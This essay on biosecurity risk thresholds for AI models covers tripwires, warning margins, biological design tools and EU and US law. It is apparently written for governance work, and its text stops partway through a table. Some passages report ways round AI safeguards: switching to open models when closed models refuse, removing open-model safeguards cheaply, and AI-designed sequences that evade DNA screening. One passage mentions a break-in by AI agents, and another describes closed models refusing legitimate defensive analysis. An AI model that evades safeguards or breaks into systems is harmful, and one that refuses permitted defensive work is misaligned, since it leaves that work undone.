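One of his tripwires is an AI that can advise someone without deep expertise as well as a human expert could. With its help, a person with a college education and some time and money would have a substantial chance of making and releasing a potentially catastrophic weapon. Another is an AI that would let several moderately resourced state programmes match a well-resourced team of the leading experts of 2023. This second tripwire might require safeguards strong enough to withstand state-backed attempts to misuse or steal the model.

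Karnofsky pairs each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run within about a year. One such test might require the model to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a weapon. A model that passed might still not enable a real attack, but no practical test could then show this. Karnofsky argues that the developer should at that point assume a strong possibility of danger and act. This would end the sequence Righetti described, in which critics answer each alarming result by asking for a harder test.

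A limit eval can also guide the design of quicker tests. If passing the limit eval requires a certain skill, a model's failure on a quick test of that skill is good evidence that it would fail the limit eval too.

An experiment suggested by Karnofsky could help show where the red line should be before any model reaches it. Researchers could have human experts advise novices remotely, in the role of a future AI. If most novices still failed, expert-level advice alone would add less risk than many people fear, and the line could be set higher. If most succeeded, developers would know in advance what an expert-level model could do.

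Large laboratory trials take so long that developers may have stronger models by the time the results arrive, as Anthropic found. A company that waited for a limit eval could therefore cross the red line before it got the results.

### How wide should the margin be?

A developer needs to start work on safeguards before a model reaches the red line, because safeguards take time to build and abilities can rise between tests. People can also get more out of the same model later with better tools and instructions, as happened with GPT-4 Turbo.

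Suppose a regulator sets the red line at a score of 60% on some test. The developer's best score rises by two points a month, it runs the test every four months, and its safeguards take six months to build. Better tools could later add five points. (All these numbers are invented.) In the worst case, the developer passes the warning level just after a test:

| Source of the gap | Points |
|---|---|
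| Four months before the next test | 8 |
| Six months to build safeguards | 12 |
| Better tools later | 5 |
| Total margin | 25 |

The warning level should therefore be 35%. If the developer built the safeguards in advance, the margin would shrink to 13 points and the warning level could rise to 47%, so the developer could go further before it had to slow down.

If progress doubled to four points a month, the margin without early preparation would grow to 45 points and the warning level would fall to 15%. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer. If he is right, margins chosen in 2025 may now be too narrow. Real progress also comes in jumps, so a new model could pass both levels at once.

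Google has already used a warning level in this way for cyberattacks. In spring 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold and that a revision within the next few months might reach the critical level. Google therefore sped up work on safeguards and began preparing a response plan. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, welcome the disclosure but object that Google alone chose the threshold, decided whether the model had crossed it and picked the response. Google has a similar alert level for biology.

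### Why "not crossed" is the easier verdict

Safety margins would matter even if tests were perfect. A separate argument for warning levels, which gained attention in June 2026 after Anthropic's decision on CB-2, is that evaluators can't ethically test whether a model can help someone make and use a weapon from start to finish. They have to test parts of the process and combine the results.

If the threshold describes a complete weapon, evaluators need good evidence on nearly every part to conclude that a model has crossed it, but only one missing or uncertain part to conclude that it has not. Even a company acting in good faith will therefore tend to conclude that its model has not crossed the threshold.

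Developers could keep the existing thresholds as red lines and add warning levels tied to single bottlenecks, committing to act when a model removes a particular obstacle. The triggers would be measurable, such as how quickly novices finish a task with the model or how often an expert has to correct the model's advice, and could be set separately for knowledge and practical work. Once a model reached a warning level, the developer would have to strengthen its safeguards or justify not doing so, instead of waiting for proof that the whole process works.

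Few novices in the Active Site trial finished the core sequence, so the trial gave little information about a threshold for completing the whole process. But a later reanalysis found that 29 of the 77 participants with access to AI models (38%) had chosen DNA pieces and a method that could have worked. A developer could set a warning level at, say, 50% on that step and learn something useful from the next trial even if nobody finished.

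### Would the alarm ever stop?

A system with many triggers could raise alarms constantly. Suppose evaluators judge six stages separately and are right 90% of the time at each. The table shows how often different rules would raise an alarm if the errors are independent.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Model that helps at all six stages | Model that helps at two | Model that helps at none |
|---|---|---|---|
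| Help found at all six stages | 53% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| At three or more | 99.9% | 29% | 2% |
| At two or more | Over 99.9% | 87% | 11% |
| At any one | Over 99.9% | 99% | 47% |

A rule that requires evidence of help at every stage misses nearly half of the models that do help throughout, which supports the complaint about complete-process thresholds. But a rule that requires evidence at only one stage, whichever it is, wrongly flags nearly half of the models that give no help at all.

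Starting with a small response would avoid much of this problem. If an alarm at one stage led only to a second, independent test of that stage, and stronger action required both tests to agree, false alarms would fall from 47% to about 6%. The cost-of-error rule also supports this approach, because a response that does little harm if the alarm is false is worth making on weak evidence. A warning could trigger a larger trial, early work on safeguards or a notice to a regulator, while restrictions that block legitimate researchers should require stronger evidence.

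Raman and colleagues similarly argue that developers should not have to treat every detectable gain as intolerable, because that would discourage them from looking carefully. They say a small gain should prompt wider or deeper testing, and they suggest a larger study whenever the confidence interval for a model's uplift includes the threshold. If the threshold were an uplift of 2, the pooled Active Site estimate of 1.4 would fall below it, but the confidence interval would include it, so the right response would be more testing rather than clearance or a ban.

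Warning levels can also become useless if new models always trigger them. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outscored most of the expert virologists who took the Virology Capabilities Test, so most leading models since then would probably have exceeded a warning level set at expert performance. Developers would need several levels for each bottleneck, each with its own response. After completing the response to one level, they would watch for the next.

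Choosing the bottlenecks still requires judgement, and an attacker may find a route around them. But a developer that commits to its triggers beforehand has less room to explain away an unwelcome result.

### When companies move the line

Critics doubt that any of these lines will hold. *Smokey, This is not ’Nam* argues that a dangerous ability usually arrives without a clear moment of alarm, and that people argue about definitions after companies have deployed the model. Its examples include AI agents with broad internet access, which earlier proposals treated as a red line and companies now sell. It also claims that models passed the line for helping novices with chemical weapons long ago. Commenters immediately disputed this, citing the equipment, materials and practical skill required, which is an example of the arguments about definitions that the post describes.

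One commenter says that ignoring or redrawing a line "is itself a signal". The post's author replies that each ignored line weakens the next, and worries that people would treat even a deadly attack as one more line crossed. Both points are reasonable. Outsiders noticed when xAI dropped its draft thresholds and when Anthropic rewrote CB-2, because both companies had published the earlier wording, but being noticed doesn't by itself make a company reverse a change.

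Public, dated criteria would make such changes easier to judge. A developer could publish each definition before testing begins and keep the old versions available. A looser definition would apply only to models the developer had not yet started to test, while a stricter one could apply at once. Developers could still correct a badly drawn line, which they will sometimes need to do as evidence improves.

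Someone outside the company also needs the power to act on the record. Newman and colleagues want governments, academics and civil society to help set the thresholds and monitor how close models come to them. They do not count industry bodies as independent, because the leading developers provide nearly all of those bodies' funding. Raman and colleagues cite a survey in which 51% to 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set thresholds for intolerable risk. A regulator with power over releases could hold a company to the definition in force when testing began, even if the company had since replaced it.

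## Do models trained on biological data need thresholds of their own?

Companies wrote almost all of the thresholds described so far with general language models in mind. Biological AI models, which learn mainly from data such as genetic sequences, differ in who builds them, who uses them and what harm they could add, so they need their own thresholds. Training computation is a poor basis for these, and testing the models directly can be dangerous. The more promising proposals are to name worrying abilities in advance and have experts look for signs of them in published research. Separate thresholds still leave a gap, because language models can now operate some biological models for people who could not do so alone.

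### Why thresholds for chat models fit badly

A threshold for a chat model often depends on how much the model helps novices. Halstead argues in the GovAI blog post *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that some biological models are more likely to extend what skilled people can do. Novices can seldom use these models, because they require both scientific knowledge and programming skills. But an expert might use one to design a pathogen that spreads more easily or kills more people than any known pathogen.

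In the expected-harm formula, *N* × *P* × *H*, a chat model mainly raises the number of attempts (*N*) and their chance of success (*P*), while a biological model may raise the harm from each success (*H*). The earlier invented example had a baseline of 200 expected deaths a year and a tolerance of 50 more. If a biological model made a successful attack ten times as deadly and changed nothing else, the total would rise to 2,000. The added 1,800 deaths would be 36 times the tolerance, but a trial that counted only how many people succeeded would show no uplift.

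The developers differ too. A few large companies build the leading chat models, whereas researchers at RAND Europe found 1,131 biological AI tools from 76 countries. In *Global Risk Index*, a presentation of that work, Zakaria (2026) notes that many of the tools need only modest computing power and open data. Academic groups build many of them and usually publish the weights so that others can check and improve their work.

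Open release rules out most of the safeguards that company thresholds trigger, such as filters and account suspensions. In *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, a white paper from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, Rivera (2025) writes that most academic groups could not afford to keep a model on a server for vetted users. They would also have to judge which applicants to trust, which they are not trained to do. A threshold for an open model therefore has to take effect before release.

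Testing biological models is also riskier than testing chat models. Evaluators of a chat model mostly look for knowledge that experts already have, but evaluators of a biological model might have to check whether it can produce a new dangerous design, and then make the design to learn whether it works.

Many protein designers object that a design on a computer harms nobody until someone makes it, and that most designs fail in the laboratory. Rivera accepts this but expects the failure rate to fall. It has already fallen for proteins designed to bind to a chosen target. A bioengineering researcher wrote in a 2026 War on the Rocks commentary that about one in a thousand of these designs worked in 2022, compared with about half in 2025. If each design succeeds or fails independently, a team would have had to test about 3,000 designs in 2022 for a 95% chance of at least one working, but only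 five in 2025.

The same trend has reached more complex designs. A Stanford team used AI to generate viruses that infect bacteria, and about 5% of the designs worked. All the working designs closely resembled known viruses, and the team still had to do a lot of work by hand. Laboratory work remains a barrier, but a threshold that relies on that barrier will need regular review.

### The 2023 reporting threshold

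In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI required developers to tell the US government about any model trained mainly on biological sequence data using more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations. The threshold for other models was 10<sup>26</sup>, a thousand times higher. Developers had to describe their plans and how they managed risk, including how they protected the model from theft. No US regulation required them to hold back a biological model that seemed too dangerous.

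While the reporting requirement was in force, Halstead counted three publicly known models that appeared to exceed 10<sup>23</sup> operations, and thought the requirement might apply to only one. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the requirement. Developers have since built genome models above the threshold (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025, *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*), so the requirement would have covered more models over time.

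Whether it would have covered the right ones is doubtful. Published estimates of training computation for three well-known models show the problem:

| Model | What it does | Training operations | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | Predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules together | 1.38 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1.4 times as much |
| AlphaFold 2 | Predicts the structures of proteins | About 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> | About 1/33 |
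| RFdiffusion | Designs new proteins | 2.14 × 10<sup>20</sup> | About 1/470 |

Rivera argues that designing new proteins could create more hazards than predicting structures, but RFdiffusion, which designs proteins, used by far the least computation of the three. A threshold low enough to include it would also include AlphaFold 2 and many other models that only make predictions. Small models can also outperform large ones at specialised tasks. One with only a handful of simple parameters ranked tenth out of 72 on a benchmark for predicting the effects of mutations.

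Compute thresholds are less useful as a first filter for models trained on biological data than for general models, because they can miss the biological models that most need scrutiny. However, a developer can estimate computation before training, when nobody can yet test the model's abilities. Large, general models of biology may also become more capable with more computation, as language models have. A compute threshold might therefore still work for those models, as long as regulators do not treat everything below it as safe.

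### Naming worrying abilities in advance

Pannu and colleagues propose starting from a model's abilities. They describe an AI ability to match each category of experiment that a 2024 US policy on pathogen research singled out as risky. Nine of the categories cover outcomes such as making a pathogen more transmissible or resistant to treatment. Four more concern pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and Pannu and colleagues propose that evaluators test for the matching abilities first. When they wrote, they thought researchers had fully demonstrated only one of the listed abilities.

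They prefer to specify abilities rather than list named pathogens because a model might help someone create an agent that isn't on any list. A list can also give false reassurance, although it is easier to follow and still makes sense for controlling access to the organisms themselves.

Under their proposal, evaluators would design a test of each ability to suit the type of model, since a protein model cannot answer exam questions. Developers and governments would decide beforehand which results indicate an unacceptable risk and how to respond. The response might be to remove dangerous knowledge from the model, restrict the model to approved users or send it to the government for a review of its risks and benefits. If a test requires laboratory work, researchers would use a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task.

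The proposal contains no numbers, so someone still has to decide how much ability is too much. One option is to base the limit on how much laboratory work remains. Suppose a regulator requires restricted access once 5% of a model's designs work on a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task. At that rate, a team would need to test about 60 designs for a 95% chance of finding one that works. The regulator could then ask whether a small group could manage 60 tests, which is easier to answer than whether the model gives "significant" help. The answer would still depend on how closely the stand-in resembles the dangerous task.

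Someone would also have to keep the list up to date. The US policy of July 2026 has already replaced the categories that Pannu and colleagues used. Rivera wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, to bring together developers and biosecurity experts to identify abilities of concern and set thresholds for them. Virologists' objections to a fixed list of banned computer experiments apply less to a list that only triggers tests.

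### The if-then strategy

*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, a 2025 report from the US National Academies, takes a similar approach. It concludes that AI helps most with ideas and designs, and that laboratory validation remains a major bottleneck. It recommends an "if-then" strategy instead of trying to predict when that will change. The strategy specifies developments to watch for and what to assess if one appears. New datasets are an early sign, because developers need the data before they can train a model on it.

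Luhachack, Connell and Berger (2026), in *From capability uplift to capability governance*, turn this strategy into a table of seven observations, each with questions to investigate and responses to consider. One observation is that models show "strong prediction of microbial phenotype from genotype", meaning they can predict from a microbe's genes how it will behave. Evaluators would then check whether the predictions cover only harmless traits or extend to dangerous ones. Possible responses include testing the model in an isolated environment, reviewing its training data and conducting a "benefit–risk assessment before broad release".

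Luhachack and colleagues acknowledge that their table sets no validated thresholds and does not determine how much risk is tolerable. "Strong prediction" is as vague as the wording of company thresholds, but this matters less here because the first response is only a closer look. The table's observations could serve as warning levels, but a regulator would need something more precise before blocking a release.

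### Expert review before direct testing

A government with a limited budget cannot test more than a thousand tools. In *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*, Smith, Rose and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, recommend that the UK government begin by reviewing published research and consulting experts.

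Their main reasons are that it is hard to choose which tools to test and that building a test can create a risk. Biological tools do such different things that a test for one kind may be useless for another, and nobody knows which steps towards a weapon are the greatest bottlenecks. Evaluators may also have to work out how to do a dangerous task before they can check whether a tool does it.

Under their approach, the literature review identifies high-risk kinds of tool. Red teams then examine those tools only if the literature leaves important questions open, and their findings can become automated tests for later models. Halstead also supports literature reviews, but thinks governments should keep the results private because publishing them could draw attention to dangerous information.

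RAND and CLTR carried out a large review of this kind, the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools. The researchers found 1,131 tools, shortlisted 367 that might be at the frontier, and assessed 57 of those in depth. They scored each tool on its abilities relevant to misuse, its maturity and how easily people can get it. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 of the 57 were rated Red, for high concern, and 15 Amber, which calls for case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 needed no immediate action. More than 60% of the Red tools are open source, according to Zakaria.

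The 13 tools rated Red are 23% of the 57 assessed but only about 1% of all those found. Neither figure measures the share of tools that are high-risk, because the researchers chose the 57 for their advanced abilities and left 310 other shortlisted tools unscored. The ratings rank tools by level of concern but do not estimate the probability of an attack, so they cannot show whether a tool exceeds a risk tolerance.

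Such an index goes out of date quickly. Most of the 57 tools had appeared within 18 months of the research. RAND is now building an observatory that will search for new tools automatically and flag some for expert review. It will include a calculator for developers to assess their own tools, though RAND says the calculator will not certify a tool as safe.

A literature review also finds a problem only after publication, when it may be too late to restrict an open model. Rivera proposes that US funding agencies require a review of risky projects before funding them and another before release. These reviews would catch some problems earlier but would not cover privately funded work.

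### Controls on training data and access

Developers can also limit a model's abilities by leaving out some training data. The developers of Evo, a model trained on the genomes of bacteria and similar organisms, excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. ESM3's developers removed potentially concerning proteins from the training data of its open version. Rivera reports that neither model's general performance suffered much, but the open version of ESM3 became much worse at a virus-related task.

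This suggests that filtering can remove a dangerous ability with little loss of the model's other abilities, but the effect may not last. Soon after Evo's release, researchers trained it further on some of the kinds of virus its developers had excluded. Rivera concludes that filtering works only if the developer also controls access to the finished model and its weights.

Restricting the data would make such retraining harder. The most sensitive data link a pathogen's genes to traits such as the severity of the disease it causes. Pannu and colleagues note that a shortage of data on biological function still limits models, which suggests that controls on a small amount of new data could be effective. These controls would need to start before publication, because nobody can recall a dataset once others have copied it.

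The All of Us programme, which the US National Institutes of Health runs for human health data, shows how this might work. It has public, registered and controlled tiers. Researchers who want the more detailed data must complete training and agree to a code of conduct, and their institution must accept responsibility for what they do. They apply once rather than for each new project.

Stricter controls would hinder useful research, because vaccine developers need much of the same pathogen data. Such controls would also favour wealthy laboratories, which can generate their own data. Rivera therefore wants controls only on sensitive or potentially high-consequence data.

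Experts disagree more about restricting access to the models. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security, recommends sorting tools by risk, offering different levels of access and checking that users are legitimate. Rivera thinks such controls on current tools would do more harm than good, because experts have not agreed which abilities are dangerous. He expects some later tools to justify controls and wants US national laboratories to host those tools for academics. Both sides could examine the 13 tools rated Red, and an in-depth assessment of those would be more useful than a general rule for all 1,131.

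### When a language model operates the tool

Separate thresholds for language and biological models would make sense if only experts could use the biological ones. In the RAND study *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested whether that is still true. They gave seven language models the software to work as agents. Four were closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and the other three can be downloaded by anyone.

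The agents first had to choose suitable tools. The researchers asked 32 plain questions about which tool performs a given function, and presented 29 scenarios that described a design goal carrying some risk. They asked each question both with a list of 53 tools to choose from and without one. Many agents scored about 80% on the plain questions, but scores on the scenarios mostly fell between 30% and 70%. Part of the drop came from refusals and content filters, mainly in the closed models. The scenarios may also have been harder, since they were different questions rather than the plain ones with context added.

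The agents then had to use two tools, one that predicts how viruses might evade immunity and one that designs proteins. Each agent had ten attempts at every version of a task. Many of the agents that did not refuse usually succeeded at the prediction task, and their failures often came from a single mistake, such as a small calculation error. Results on the design task were more mixed, especially with a viral protein. Extra biological detail in the instructions did not reliably improve results.

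Refusals and content filters stopped Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on most of the tasks involving viral proteins, though both did well with a harmless fluorescent protein. The best downloadable models were about as reliable as the closed ones on that harmless task and seldom refused any task, so an attacker who met a refusal could switch to one of them.

These results do not show that novices can design a weapon. The researchers installed the software in advance, tested only basic operation and never made the designs to see if they worked. They had no human comparison group, so they could not measure uplift. They may also have underestimated what an agent could do with a person correcting its mistakes.

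Even so, the study shows why testing each kind of model alone could miss a risk. Suppose a novice has a 2% chance of succeeding at a design step, and correct use of a biological tool raises that to 20%. A novice working alone operates the tool correctly 5% of the time, but an agent does so 70% of the time. (These numbers are invented.)

| What the novice has | Chance of success | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
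| Neither model | 2% | Baseline |
| The language model only | 2% | 1 |
| The biological tool only | 2.9% | 1.45 |
| Both | 14.6% | 7.3 |

If the limit were an uplift of 2, each model would pass alone, but the two combined would far exceed it. Evaluators need to test them together, with safeguards off to measure ability and on to measure protection.

Nobody can test every combination, so testers have to choose which tools to include. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) focuses on tools that materially help with design, engineering or planning experiments, and leaves out many that only analyse or classify. The Red tools in the Global Risk Index would be a reasonable place to start. Language-model companies are better placed than academics to run these tests because they have more money and control the agents' safeguards.

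A company would also have to repeat the tests when an important new tool appeared, even if its own model had not changed. The results could affect both whether the company releases the agent and what the agent is allowed to do. Luhachack and colleagues suggest that an agent without tools may need only ordinary guidance on responsible use, while one that can order materials or run laboratory equipment may need formal controls, such as human approval before each outside action.

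## What does the law require, and what should follow when a threshold is crossed?

European and US laws now require the largest AI developers to assess catastrophic risks and explain how they manage them. These laws don't set a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe, so each developer still sets its own risk tolerance. The laws also leave developers to decide most of their response when a model crosses a threshold. How strong that response needs to be depends on defences outside the company, such as DNA order screening, and on whether anyone can download the model.

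### The EU's rules

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, including the risk that a model helps someone develop biological weapons. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives developers a detailed way to comply. Signing is optional, and developers may show compliance by other means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regards the code's safety chapter as a minimum standard that could also shape expectations outside Europe.

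The fourth commitment in that chapter comes closest to a risk tolerance. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's summary, a signatory must specify its own criteria for accepting systemic risk, determine whether a model meets them, and use the result to decide whether to develop, sell or use the model. Signatories also agree to estimate the likelihood and severity of each systemic risk. Most company frameworks lacked these elements when Stelling and colleagues scored them in 2025. But the code sets no numerical limit, so two companies could both follow the procedure with tolerances that differ by a factor of a thousand.

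The code does restrict how companies reach their conclusions. Signatories accept that they will often need methods at least as good as the state of the art, unless a simpler method can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk. A company that cannot rule out dangerous help from its model would not qualify for this exception. The company's duty therefore depends on the quality of existing methods, and the best ones for biology may still be poor.

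Signatories must also have independent outside evaluators test their models. The encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes exemptions for companies that cannot appoint a qualified evaluator and for models that are "similarly safe" to one that already complies. The second exemption depends partly on comparable benchmark scores, which makes it risky in biology, where so many tests are saturated that two very different models could score about the same.

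The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, require access to a model or order a recall, and the Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could therefore challenge a company whose criteria were plainly too lax, though it has no official number to compare them with.

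### Severity without likelihood in US law

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including any later fine-tuning. That threshold is ten times the EU's and about 700 times AlphaFold 3's estimated training compute, so the law doesn't cover most specialised biological models. According to CalMatters, it requires large developers to write, publish and implement their own safety frameworks. The law firm Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists three further duties: publishing a report before giving third parties a new model, sending assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and reporting critical safety incidents.

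The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. This makes a published promise enforceable, unlike the promises companies made at the Seoul summit, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less.

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the main part of SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists expert-level help with creating or releasing a biological weapon among the dangers the law addresses. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, an earlier draft set the casualty figure at 100 people and would have required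 audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the audits.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same level of harm. Anterola and colleagues read both laws as requiring companies to mitigate risks of that size. Neither law sets an acceptable likelihood. "Foreseeable and material" excludes remote possibilities, but one company might treat a 1-in-1,000 chance as material while another disregards anything below 1 in 20. Britain's Health and Safety Executive also chose 50 deaths for its criterion on major industrial accidents, but added a frequency limit of 1 in 5,000 a year.

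A likelihood requirement that ignores severity can be worse than no likelihood requirement. An earlier version of the New York bill, for example, counted only harm that was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. If "probable" means more likely than not, that version would have covered a 60% chance of killing 51 people but not a 1% chance of killing a million, even though the second has more than 300 times as many expected deaths.

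The law also sets a far lower level of harm than company thresholds do. OpenAI's definition of severe harm begins at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns weapons that could do as much damage as COVID-19, which caused about 7 million confirmed deaths according to RAND (2026), or 140,000 times the statutory number. The 1995 sarin attack in Tokyo killed 14 people and injured thousands. It would probably meet the statutory definition if a model had contributed, but it would fall well short of CB-2. A developer that assesses only pandemic risks could overlook attacks that the law covers.

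In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on AI. The Associated Press reported that the accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces criticism but no legal penalty.

### What a developer can do

These laws mostly regulate a company's procedure, so the developer chooses what to do when a model crosses a threshold. The main responses protect against different things:

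| Response | What it protects against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| More testing | Acting on a mistaken result | Harm while the test runs, if the model is already available |
| Filtering requests and answers | Misuse through the developer's own service | Jailbreaks, and use of a stolen copy |
| Vetted access | Misuse by people who cannot show a legitimate purpose | Insiders, and people who deceive the vetting process |
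| Stronger security | Theft of the model | Misuse by permitted users |
| Withholding release | Misuse by the public | Theft, and the loss of the model's benefits |

Filtering is often the first response because it leaves most of a model usable, but it can obstruct biologists as well as attackers. An update to Claude Fable 5 in August 2026 cut its mistaken blocks on ordinary biology questions by about 85%, according to Hindustan Times. Fewer mistaken blocks can justify filtering at a lower chance of danger. Suppose that failing to protect a dangerous model did 20 times as much harm as filtering a harmless one, which justified filtering at a 5% chance of danger. If mistaken blocks were the only harm from filtering, cutting them by 85% would raise the ratio to about 133 and lower the cut-off to less than 1%. This assumes that the better filter still stops as many dangerous requests, which the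 company would have to test.

Vetted access suits researchers whose work a filter would still obstruct. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have such programmes, according to The Irish Times' *One screw-up ... and we will destroy any remaining trust*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested building on the procedures that pharmaceutical companies use for dangerous materials. That would work well for large companies but less well for an independent researcher or a small laboratory in a country where few institutions have such procedures.

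Security is harder for small developers. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025), METR's policy director, Chris Painter, said that a company can reach the frontier of AI development with fewer than 30 people. Such a company might have to stop its research and put the whole team to work on security. Painter still saw an advantage in linking security to capability thresholds, because once managers realise that missing safeguards could delay the next model, they hire people to build them earlier.

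A developer can also give defenders a model before releasing it to the public. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos in spring 2026, when selected companies and agencies used it to find and fix software flaws. Early access would probably protect people less in biology, because defenders can't protect a population from a new pathogen the way they can patch software. Restricted access would have to last long enough for them to improve detection, vaccines or treatments.

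### RAND's nine mitigations

An attacker who gets past a model's safeguards still needs materials and time, and must avoid detection. In August, RAND (2026) proposed nine mitigations that would act at different points in an attack. The strategy is aimed at events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19, which is even further from the statutory level of 50 casualties.

| Purpose | Number of mitigations | What they involve |
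|---|---|---|
| Restrict information and AI tools | 3 | Safeguards for open models, and managed access to sensitive AI systems |
| Restrict materials | 1 | Wider screening of biological products and the people who order them |
| Detect misuse | 2 | Real-time monitoring of AI use, and sharing warning signs between organisations |
| Deter attacks | 3 | Early warning of outbreaks, identification of the attacker, and rapid response |

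Restrictions work best against individuals with few resources. A state can train its own models and make its own materials, so it is more likely to be deterred by the chance that it will be identified or that its attack will achieve little. Public health preparation therefore helps deter attacks as well as respond to them. Deterrence is weaker against someone who doesn't care about getting caught, or who wants to cause as much death as possible.

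Sharing warning signs is meant to catch people who question several models and order from several suppliers so that each company sees only one ambiguous request. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, which summarises the strategy, reports that such sharing would require a central system that no organisation could provide alone. The system would also hold records about many innocent biologists, so it would need strict rules on who may search it.

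RAND warns that some of the nine will take years to build and that several lose their effect if the United States acts alone. The strategy would also make some research harder, because biological data and tools from universities are mostly open and it would put the most dangerous data behind tiers of access. The lead author, Steph Guerra, told Axios that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed" (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026). If she is right, governments have some time to build the slower defences, but probably not enough to wait for clearer proof of danger.

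Screening DNA orders is one of the more developed measures. An order shows both what the customer wants and who they are, as the Institute for Progress's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* points out, so a supplier can stop a dangerous order and report the customer. The institute counted fewer than 50 people worldwide who work on this full-time.

Screening requirements do not yet cover the whole private market in the United States, according to the Belfer Center. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the signatories of an open letter asking Congress to make screening and record-keeping universal, but Congress had not done so by early November 2026. Partial coverage protects much less than it seems to, because if nine in ten suppliers screen their orders, an attacker who can identify the tenth may face almost no barrier.

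### How outside defences change the tolerable capability

A risk tolerance limits harm, and a model's abilities are only one cause of harm. Better defences elsewhere can therefore make a more capable model acceptable under the same tolerance. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts similarly estimated that the risk from a capable model would be much lower if developers protected the model and governments required DNA screening.

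The earlier invented example had a baseline of 200 expected deaths a year and a tolerance of 50 added deaths, so the largest tolerable uplift was 1.25. Suppose universal screening now stops nine in ten of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. The baseline falls to 20, and the largest tolerable uplift rises to 3.5. Expected deaths at the limit fall from 250 to 70 a year, so the public is safer even though the permitted model is more capable.

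That calculation fails if the model also helps attackers get around the screening. Suppose it doubles the chance of success at the other stages and raises the chance of passing the screen from 10% to 20%. Expected deaths rise from 20 to 80, and the 60 added deaths exceed the tolerance. A test that ignored screening would measure an uplift of only 2. This is a realistic concern. *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, 2026) notes that AI-designed sequences can evade traditional screening, and AI agents outperformed the median expert at a screening-evasion task in Liu and colleagues' tests.

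A developer that relies on an outside defence should name it in its risk assessment and test the model against it. A defence that is only planned should not count yet. If an existing defence weakens, the capability threshold should become stricter, even if the model has not changed.

### Models that anyone can download

Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot filter requests, close accounts or see what users are doing. The latest evidence suggests that these models are now capable and that their safeguards are weak. RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that researchers tested several, found their abilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models, and found that removing their safeguards was cheap and easy. In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute found less progress in protecting open models than closed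 ones, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

The RAND tests do not show that open models enable attacks. Guerra describes getting information from a model as one small step on a long path, and the RAND researchers could not measure the risk of the whole process.

Developers of open models seldom report testing for the added risk of open weights. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the main evaluation practices they proposed for open weights, and most met none. This may reflect poor testing, poor reporting or both, but outsiders cannot assume that a model is safe when its developer reports no tests.

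Open models also benefit researchers, who can study them directly, and organisations, which can run them without depending on another company. In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. They argued that openness helps people find and fix flaws and that defenders need tools as capable as the attackers'. Hugging Face needed such tools when it investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Closed models refused to help with the analysis because it resembled an attack, so the company used open ones.

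That example is about software, where a defender can respond with the same model within hours. The defensive argument is weaker in biology because, even if a model helped someone design a vaccine quickly, testing it and vaccinating people would still take months. The argument for research access is stronger, though vetted access to a closed model could provide some of the same benefit.

A regulator does not have to choose between banning open weights and permitting all of them. It can apply a stricter threshold to them. Suppose that a filter on a company's servers prevents 80% of the harm a model would add, and that open release makes the unfiltered harm 1.5 times as great because people can copy and modify the model. With a baseline of 200 expected deaths and a tolerance of 50 more, the limits would be:

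| Type of release | Expected deaths added by an uplift of 2 | Largest tolerable uplift |
|---|---|---|
| On the company's servers, with the filter | 40 | 2.25 |
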